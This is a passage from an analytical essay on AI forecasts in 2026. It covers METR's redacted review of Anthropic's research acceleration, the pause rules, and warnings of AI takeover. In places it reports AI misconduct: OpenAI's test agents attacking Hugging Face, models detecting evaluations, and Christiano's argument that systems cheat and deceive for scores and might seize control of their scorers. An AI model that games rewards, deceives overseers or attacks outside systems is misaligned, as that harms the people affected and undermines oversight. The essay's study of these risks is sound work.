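METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The full version ran to about 100 pages, according to thezvi. The public version has a table of what METR saw but could not describe, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

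Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster and reveal commercial secrets. The first reason deserves some weight, because publishing the full evidence for this warning might help bring about the outcome it describes. The second reason serves the company's own interest, and outsiders cannot tell which reason explains a given deletion.

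Lifland and colleagues are in almost the same position as everyone else, because they base their forecast on METR's judgment of evidence that they describe only through METR's report. Readers can hold them accountable for how they used METR's figures, but only METR can answer for its guess of 80%, and only Anthropic can answer for hiding the data.

There is some reason to trust METR's judgment. Its May review found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had also not expected a large acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed.

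There are also reasons for caution. METR disclosed that one member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic. The person declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the team and notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. A claim that the company's products are improving twice as fast may appeal to investors.

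An outside reader can find what a company's public statement leaves out, as an episode from August shows. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and then said the speedup might plausibly exceed two after all. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close Anthropic thought it was to its own threshold.

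A second evaluator could read the full report under the same terms and say whether it reached the same conclusion. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the material. Less drastically, METR could publish a digital fingerprint of the full report now and agree with Anthropic to release the text in two years, when the methods will be out of date. Anyone could then check whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

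METR could also publish predictions that anyone can check without confidential information, such as what Anthropic's released models will score on Epoch's public index by a given date. If scores keep rising by 29 points a year instead of 15, they will be 7 points higher after six months. The test would be rough, because Anthropic withholds its best models for months and many of the tests in the index are close to their maximum score. But METR would lose credibility if the prediction failed, a risk it doesn't take with a conclusion that no outsider can examine.

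### Money and governments

Forecasts of AI progress may also change its pace. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that scenarios like *AI 2027* help draw money and governments into a race, because investors want to own the winner and no government wants its rival to win. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht objects that such scenarios are really company plans. In a footnote to the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues deny wanting to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and say they hope their story does not come true.

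They denied a charge about their motives, which doesn't answer Marcus's point about the scenario's effects. The depositors in Merton's parable caused their bank to fail without meaning to. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, but nobody has shown that the scenario changed an investment or a government budget. Before it appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all said that AGI would come within five years, so an investor looking for a reason to spend already had one.

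Marcus's charge is therefore a reasonable conjecture. An internal memo from an investment fund or a defence ministry citing the scenario as a reason to spend more would be better evidence. The November update could have the same effect. It calls for an industry-wide pause, but it also warns that China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher. A government could respond to that warning by tightening security or by developing AI faster.

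The update also combines a forecast with a demand for action, which the 2025 scenario avoided. This again raises Schneider's conflict between being honest and being effective. The project's bets give readers some protection, because a forecaster who exaggerates for effect should lose money, but $100 is a small loss.

### Pauses and proposals to slow down

Companies slowed some of their work in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training in August (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026) and paused training of its latest models in September. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia did not.

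On the evidence so far, forecasters can claim little credit for OpenAI's pauses or Amodei's appeal. The pauses came after OpenAI's own AI agents had attacked outside systems, and The Indian Express describes the appeal as a response to hacking incidents of this kind. METR's report and the forecast for 2027 came out in November, too late to have caused either. The 2025 scenario might have prepared people to take the incidents seriously, as earlier ozone models did for the Antarctic hole, but nobody has tested that.

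The November forecast may yet have more influence. Later that month, according to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models had changed and proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing the industry. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word of a text, so a lower figure is better. A perplexity of eight means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Companies could agree to reduce perplexity no faster than a set rate, but they would all have to use the same texts, and the measure would miss improvements from later stages of training.

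### Forecasts as training data

A third route is unique to AI. Companies train language models on huge collections of text, including predictions that AI will deceive people and seize power. In 2025 the AI researcher Alex Turner suggested in *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models* that a model might learn from such text how an AI is supposed to behave, and then behave that way. He proposed that companies filter out some of this text or add more examples of AI behaving well.

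Experiments have since supported part of the idea. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models, small by current standards, on different mixtures of text about AI. In tests, extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose harmful actions more often, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Training the models afterwards to be helpful weakened these effects but did not remove them.

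Text about AI can change how a model behaves, at least when researchers deliberately add a lot of it to the training data. Nobody has shown that *AI 2027* has changed any model. A single scenario is a tiny part of the text that a large model learns from, even counting all the articles about it. Because the effect is on behavior, it could make a forecast of catastrophe more likely to come true without making a superhuman AI researcher arrive any sooner.

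### What a six-month pause would do to the forecast

The forecast for 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". All the leading companies could stop work on more capable models from 1 January to 30 June 2027, partly because the forecast alarmed them. If no superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of that year, critics would say that the forecast had failed, and the forecasters would reply that its condition had not been met.

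The simplest answer is to move the test date by six months, to 30 June 2028. This makes a large difference to the scores. Suppose the forecasters gave the milestone a 60% chance, a sceptic gave it 20%, and it arrives in April 2028. Under the old date, the forecasters get a Brier score of 0.36 and the sceptic gets 0.04, where lower is better. Under the new date, the forecasters get 0.16 and the sceptic gets 0.64.

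But a six-month extension is right only if the pause stops progress completely. Researchers could keep developing algorithms during a pause in training, and chip factories would keep working, so the companies might restart with better methods and more computing power. The right extension depends on how much progress the pause prevented.

| What happens from January to June 2027 | Progress lost | New test date |
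|---|---|---|
| Every leading company stops all work on more capable models | 6 months | 30 June 2028 |
| Large training runs stop, but other work keeps progress at half its usual rate | 3 months | 31 March 2028 |
| One company pauses while equally advanced rivals carry on | None | 31 December 2027 |

A capability index could replace some of the guesswork. At the usual 29 points a year, scores would rise 14.5 points in six months. If they rose only 5 points during the six-month pause, about a third of the usual progress would have continued. The companies would have lost about four months, so the new test date would be the end of April 2028. The forecasters and their critics would have to choose the index before the pause, because afterwards each side would prefer the index that favoured its case.

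They would also have to agree on what counts as a pause. OpenAI's interruptions in 2026 were deliberate, but a few weeks at one company should not excuse a forecast about the whole industry. A recession or a war over Taiwan could cause a longer delay, but the delay would not be deliberate, so the forecasters should take the blame for not accounting for it. The rules below are invented, but they cover the main disputes.

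| Question | A possible rule |
|---|---|
| What counts as a substantial slowdown? | At least three of the four leading companies stop large training runs for 60 days or more |
| What does not count? | Recessions, wars, chip shortages, and delays at a single company |
| Who decides whether it happened? | Outside evaluators who can see the companies' computing records |
| When is the new test date? | 31 December 2027 plus the progress lost, on an index named in advance |
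| How will anyone know that the milestone has arrived? | A panel compares a team of AI systems with a team of leading researchers on the same unpublished problems |

The last rule matters even if nobody pauses. The project defines a superhuman AI researcher by what a company would prefer if it had to choose between AI and people, and no company is likely to make that choice in public. A company might also keep the system secret for months. Without an agreed test, both sides could still be arguing at the end of 2027 about whether the milestone had been reached.

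The forecasters should also publish an unconditional figure. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, and that the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60% without one and 15% with one. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.465. They could truthfully say both that the milestone is likely in 2027 without a slowdown and that it will probably not arrive that year. Some of their disagreement with Mowshowitz could arise because he does not attach the same condition to his figure.

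If the pause became permanent, the forecast could never be tested, and the forecasters should get neither blame nor credit for it. Readers could still judge them by their shorter-term forecasts for dates before the pause. One of those, the August model's estimate of how much AI would be speeding up research by November, already looks far too low if METR is right. Lifland and colleagues could add to that record now by stating how large they expect the speed-up to be in early 2027.

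## Forecasts of AI catastrophe and whether they deserve authority

If no superhuman AI researcher exists at the end of 2027, everyone will see that the forecast of one was wrong. Forecasts that AI will kill everyone are harder to judge, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct one. In the autumn of 2026, several people inside or close to the leading AI companies made such forecasts, which reached far more people than earlier ones had.

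### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts.

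The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

In November, Paul Christiano warned in public lectures that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and until 2026 was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could not stop them. He thought many people might well die, but a takeover in his sense does not require extinction.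 He gave figures for the coming year in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | None, only "could" | None |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Ten years | More than 10% | None |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | One year | About one in three | Developers do not slow down |
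| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | Closer to 10% than to 1% | None, but well above 10% if developers go full speed ahead |
| Christiano | AI takeover | None | About 50% | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |

Coxon's "could" gives an audience almost nothing to check. Hubinger named an event, a deadline and a minimum probability, but not what he expected AI companies to do in the meantime. Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. If companies do so and everyone survives, nobody will know whether Hubinger's 10% already allowed for a slowdown. Of the three men's forecasts, Christiano's are the most useful because he separated what would happen if AI development went at full speed from what he expects to happen.

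Journalists soon mixed these forecasts up. A columnist in The Irish Times credited an Anthropic "whistleblower" with a more than 10% chance of extinction by the 2030 World Cup. This combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date and more than doubles the risk per year. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quoted Christiano as giving a 20% chance that within a year people would be unable to live normally because of AI. The quote was apparently misattributed, since *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) had quoted the same words five days earlier from a post by another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris.

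### What earlier warnings claimed

Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* lists several researchers who had already left AI companies over safety, beginning with Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), the writer Ioan Marc Jones concludes that the industry keeps crying wolf. Critics often cite warnings such as OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019 and the 2023 open letter that called for a pause as false alarms.

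In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text. It held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. In November it released the full model and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay can hardly have prevented much, because two graduate students had published their own copy in August. The warning was therefore probably a false alarm, but it concerned harms such as spam, so the episode is poor evidence about forecasts of extinction.

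The signatories of a 2023 letter asked AI companies to stop work for six months on models more powerful than GPT-4 and concentrate on making existing systems reliable. Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023) counted 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk. The signatories asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation, but they did not predict that it would end if companies refused to pause, and they gave no probability or date. The leading companies carried on and civilisation survived, but that outcome is no reason to blame the signatories for a failed forecast or credit them with a good one.

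Christiano has a longer record. In 2023 he told an interviewer that there was perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die. He gave no deadline, so three years without a takeover are little evidence against his forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his most obvious mistake was expecting AI to advance much more slowly than it has. He underestimated AI progress rather than exaggerating it, but that doesn't show that he is right about takeover.

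### Why survival settles so little

Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance within ten years and another gives it 0.5%, and an audience thinks each is equally likely to be right. If everyone is still alive after ten years, the probability that the first forecaster was right becomes

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.995) = 0.475.

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10%, another puts it at 0.5%, and a reader initially thinks each is equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, the reader's confidence in the first forecaster should fall by only 2.5 percentage points, from 50% to about 47.5%. Extinction would favour the first forecaster by twenty to one, but nobody would be left to credit her.

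Even a century may not be enough to show which forecasters were right about AI catastrophe. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group gave an existential catastrophe caused by AI a 20% chance by 2100, and the sceptical group gave it 0.12%. If 2100 arrives without one, an audience that initially thought each group equally likely to be right should still give the concerned group a 44% chance of having been right.

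Scoring makes the problem worse, because an employer can pay a bonus for a forecast about extinction only if people survive. If they do, the Brier score is 0.01 for a forecast of 10%, 0.000025 for a forecast of 0.5%, and a perfect zero for a forecast of 0%. A forecaster who cares only about the bonus should therefore say that extinction is impossible, whatever she believes.

Short deadlines make forecasts easier to test. If Christiano gave a takeover a 10% chance every year and a sceptic gave it 0.5%, ten years without a takeover would reduce the audience's confidence in Christiano from 50% to about 27%. His forecast of superintelligence is even easier to test. If a sceptic gave it a 2% chance, a single year without superintelligence would reduce confidence in him from 50% to 40%, provided that developers had not slowed down.

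In *AI #194*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects critics to declare all the forecasters of AI catastrophe discredited if 2027 is uneventful. He thinks the forecasters should lose some credibility, roughly as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver gave Donald Trump about a 29% chance when others gave him 1%. Someone who began by thinking Silver's forecast and the 1% forecast equally likely to be right would, after a Clinton victory, have given Silver's about a 42% chance of being the right one.

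The comparison is too harsh on someone who gives a takeover in 2027 a 10% chance, and too lenient on someone who says that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive that year. Suppose the second forecaster means 60% by "probably", a sceptic says 5%, and a reader initially thinks each is equally likely to be right. After a year with neither the milestone nor a deliberate slowdown, the reader should give the forecaster only about a 30% chance of being the one who is right. The same person may make both forecasts, and an uneventful year should reduce confidence in the second much more than in the first.

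### The tournament of 2022

Because people can learn so little about these forecasts by waiting to see what happens, researchers have looked for other ways to judge them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts on particular threats and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on short-range questions. They forecast the dangers of the coming century and tried to persuade each other.

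According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave human extinction from any cause a 6% chance by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.38%, while the experts on AI put it at about 3%.

Some of the short-range questions have now been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. On three other tests of AI, the experts gave the actual result two to three and a half times the probability that the superforecasters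 did.

If an audience had to choose between the two groups' views of AI progress and started at even odds, the Olympiad result alone would move it to 79% in favour of the experts. Ten years of survival would move it by 2.5 points. An audience can therefore learn far more from intermediate events than from survival, but those events are direct evidence about the speed of AI progress, not about whether AI will kill anyone.

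But the experts were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Neither group beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. Participants who did well on the short-range questions were just as worried about extinction as those who did badly. This is disappointing for anyone who hoped, as Rode and Fischbeck did with climate forecasts, that accuracy on small forecasts would show whom to trust on large ones. Another batch of questions will have answers in 2030.

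Forecasts of how fast AI will progress still matter, because views of the danger depend on it. In May and June 2026 the institute asked a panel of experts about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly. Rapid progress meant that AI would match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' figure without assuming either speed as 2%. An expert with these views who saw rapid progress would have to raise her estimate from 2% to 5%, even though no catastrophe had occurred.

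### Paying forecasters to predict each other

The tournament's organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward long-range forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring. In the basic form of this method, two separate groups answer the same question, and the organisers pay each forecaster according to how close she comes to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to think carefully and answer honestly, her best prediction of its median is her own estimate of the right answer.

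The method gives people a reason to work on questions whose answers nobody can check, and it removes the reward for saying zero. But it penalises a forecaster who thinks everyone else is wrong. Suppose she believes the chance of extinction is 10% but expects the other group to say 1%. Under a squared-error rule, she would expect a penalty of (0.10 − 0.01)² = 0.0081 for answering honestly and none for answering 1%.

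The participants who best predicted other people's views also gave lower chances of extinction from every cause. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists this among the reasons to favour the lower AI figures. It is a weak reason, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Most participants in the tournament gave low figures, so those who did the same would have found the others' views easier to guess. Reciprocal scoring can show what careful people expect other careful people to conclude, but they may all be wrong.

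### Smaller disasters

Another approach is to forecast disasters that would leave survivors who could measure the losses. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook. Every week several leading AI models search the web and estimate the chances of harms ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. They include a short explanation and their main sources. Tim Harford, a columnist at the *Financial Times*, reports that the models put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

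The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses AI models to forecast many levels of harm every week, which would tire a human panel. Inconsistencies should be easy to find in so many forecasts. The models also estimate how the risks change if AI advances faster or slower than expected. But they can read what human experts have published, so their agreement with those experts is not independent support. The institute says the best models now approach superforecasters in accuracy, but it measured this on questions with known answers. The tournament gives little reason to think that such accuracy carries over to forecasts of extinction.

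Harford suggests that people might learn something about larger losses from smaller ones. That depends on whether the two camps disagree about the smaller losses, and so far they hardly do. The expert panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and superforecasters gave a 70% chance. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031, which implies overall chances of about 16% and 18% respectively. A disaster of that size in 2029 would therefore not show which group was right about extinction. It might even make extinction less likely, since some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules.

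A panel led by researchers at MIT was much more pessimistic. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. They surely overlap, so the chance is lower, but it could still be far above 16%. People will be able to compare the two panels' accuracy within a few years. They should count only deaths and financial losses, because the MIT panel's definition of catastrophe also includes "civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy", and its members could argue indefinitely about whether that had occurred.

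### A bet paid in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned for years that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In 2017 he made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan on whether AI would end the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky could not collect winnings after the end of the world, so Caplan paid him $100 at once. If AI has not ended the world by that date, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

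We can infer little from the bet about the probability of doom that Yudkowsky had in mind, because the bet is also a loan. If we ignore interest, the terms make sense for him only if he thinks the chance of doom is at least 50%. But receiving $100 and repaying $200 thirteen years later amounts to paying interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation, which many borrowers would accept without expecting the world to end. Yudkowsky was still prepared to lose money and face public embarrassment on a fixed date, which most people who warn of extinction have not done.

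Larger bets would be more informative but harder to arrange. The optimist has to trust that the pessimist will still have the money years later, and a pessimist who really expects the world to end may have spent it. A win for Caplan in 2030 would also be weaker evidence than it seemed, because survival would be only about twice as likely on a sceptic's view as on the view of someone who gave doom a 50% chance.

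### Whether the numbers mean anything

Some critics think nobody should use these probabilities to make policy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that the figures do not come from a validated model or method. They write that if two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, anyone would ask for the evidence. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and it cannot give one if the forecaster never supplied it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

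The forecasters themselves concede much of this. Christiano said that any number is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion". Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz, who wrote *Prophecy* (2026), draws a stronger conclusion. The Irish Times quotes her as writing that predictions of AI catastrophe are "all over the place because we are clueless". Yet she also thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth. If the forecasters are clueless, the superforecasters' 0.38% is as much a guess as 10%, so she needs another reason to prefer it.

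Governments also can't avoid the decision by rejecting every forecast, since doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is small. But they can often act without choosing between the forecasters. Suppose a system of inspections would remove one hundredth of the risk of extinction. In a world of 8 billion people, that would save 8 million lives on average if the risk is 10%, and 400,000 if it is 0.5%. Inspections are probably worth the money in either case. A long ban on new models, which might delay new medicines, could be justified if the risk is 10% but not if it is 0.5%.

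Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the same multiplication would justify preparing for aliens, since anyone can invent a probability and multiply it by eight billion. This is a good reason to demand an argument along with the number, and Christiano offers one. He argues that companies train AI systems to get high scores, that such systems increasingly cheat and deceive people to get them, and that taking control of whoever awards the scores is the extreme form of cheating. Critics can examine each of these steps, whereas Hubinger's post contained no argument that they could examine in this way.

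Harford questions the purpose of estimates of AI doom. People make predictions to start conversations, get attention and build reputations, as well as to make decisions. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. He describes a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not ask whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops. He wonders whether swapping estimates of doom is a way to start serious conversations about AI or to avoid them.

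Ezra Karger, who helped run the 2022 tournament, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who argue about policy usually hide their assumptions about the risk. He says a published set of probabilities lets them say where they disagree and why. The figures don't have to be correct for that purpose, but they need conditions attached. A minister who hears Hubinger's "more than 10%" learns that he is worried, but Christiano's figures would also show the minister that Christiano thinks the speed of development makes a large difference.

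Véliz also argues that alarm can increase the danger, because frightened people may freeze or hand power to anyone who promises safety. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports Coxon's complaint that companies use excessive fear of OpenAI and of China to justify moving faster, which is one way warnings could become self-fulfilling. But the most visible reactions in September were efforts to restrict AI, with politicians calling for regulation and Senator Bernie Sanders drafting a bill to ban superintelligence.

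### Forecasts as company plans

Benjamin Recht's *The Doom Franchise* (2026) makes a more political objection, beginning with two scholars of science and policy. Sheila Jasanoff calls mathematical risk assessments "technologies of hubris" because they make uncertain judgments look like technical results and shut out people without the approved expertise. Daniel Sarewitz argues that science is bad at ending political disputes because opponents can always ask for another study, and that politicians eventually set the science aside and do what they prefer.

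Recht thinks AI is a worse case because, unlike climate scientists, the people making the forecasts can make them come true. A company with enough money can build what its engineers have promised. He calls scenarios like *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts", and thinks they express the ambitions of engineers, executives and investors.

Recht's objection is strongest against confident dates. If a company says it will automate its research by 2028 and a forecaster repeats this, the forecast adds little evidence. But a plan backed by enormous sums is still a reason to expect the result, so the objection gives people who fear that result no reason to fear it less. The objection is also weak against forecasts of extinction, which no company plans to cause. Recht replies that technologists want a machine god that will either kill people or keep them as pets. That claim is hard to reconcile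 with Christiano's wish for companies to pause or with Coxon's resignation.

His complaint about whose expertise counts is stronger. According to an article in Prospect, journalists mostly assumed after Coxon's post that the people who build AI know best. In the same article, the linguist Emily Bender objects that the news treats insiders as experts and critics as token sceptics. Building a system gives people useful knowledge of it, but forecasting a takeover also requires knowledge of governments, armies, computer security and how people behave in a crisis.

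Journalists could separate what an insider has seen from what the insider expects. Coxon could testify that AI models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them. He could say less about his employer's conduct. He had spent only four months at Anthropic and told the news site Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared what competitive pressure would do later. That fear may be reasonable, but it is a forecast, and his job gives it less authority than it gives his account of the models.

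### Whether the alarm is marketing

Jones calls the warnings "criti-hype", meaning that the industry advertises the power of its products by criticising them. A product that might be powerful enough to end the world makes its company sound like a good investment, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Jones also suspects that companies ask for regulation because it would raise their rivals' costs. His criticism is narrower than his tone suggests, because he accepts that AI systems that build biological weapons or attack vital infrastructure are serious risks.

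The charge fits some warnings badly. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, but he needed to stay for six to receive his shares. He gained an enormous audience but nothing from a higher share price. Hubinger still works there, but a company preparing to sell shares would not normally want a senior employee to announce that it has no plan for its most serious problem. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board and asks AI companies to pause the work that investors are paying for.

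People outside the companies share the concern. Noahpinion cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers, published in 2024, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 5% to 10%, depending on the wording. Even the superforecasters, who had no AI products to sell, put the risk above zero. These figures are much older than the share sale, so Anthropic cannot have invented the worry to promote the sale.

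Wennerberg accepts that safety researchers mean what they say, but understands why others find it hard to believe. Most people who expected a 10% chance of extinction next year would be distraught, whereas Hubinger cheerfully mentioned his estimate and went on working at an AI company. Wilkins makes a similar point about Christiano's seat on the board. According to Stanciuc, insiders usually say they stay because someone less careful will take the lead if they stop. This may be a rationalisation, but it makes their conduct consistent with sincere fear.

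Sincere forecasters can still be wrong. Paul Ehrlich seems to have believed his mistaken predictions of famine. If someone sacrifices something to give a warning, that is good evidence that they are honest, but not that they are right. Agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence if they all talk to each other. Mother Jones describes the researchers who fear extinction as a small world and notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and gave a similar warning in the same weeks.

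When outsiders can check evidence themselves, they don't have to trust anyone's motives. The best example of such evidence so far is the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Christiano argues that the attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. Those are large exceptions, but readers can study the incident and decide how much they matter.

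METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic is less useful for this purpose because Anthropic redacted key evidence. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI later published more detailed data and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. That result weakens the case for a takeover within a year, and its publication is some evidence against the theory that AI companies publish whatever makes their products sound most powerful.

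### How AI warnings affect the public

Many critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argued in Prospect that rules designed around "a future fantasy" would leave the real holders of power alone.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms throughout.

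This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry to share out. It does not refute Stilgoe, whose main concern is what governments do. A parliament has limited time, and a month of hearings on superintelligence may leave none for biased software, even if voters care about both. Participants also saw only a few headlines, so nobody can infer from their answers how people respond to months of coverage like that of autumn 2026.

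The public was not especially alarmed before then. In the institute's survey of May and June 2026, ordinary people gave a 35% chance that AI would cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts and superforecasters gave about twice that.

Hoes and Gilardi measured worry about AI, not trust in the people who warn about it. Researchers could test trust by showing people Hubinger's figure alone, the same figure with conditions like Christiano's, or Coxon's "could", then asking how much a 2027 without a catastrophe would change their opinion of the forecaster. The icy-road experiments suggest that a stated probability would protect trust in a forecaster better than a bare warning. But the students in those experiments had sixty nights of practice, which is impossible with a catastrophe that would end the world.
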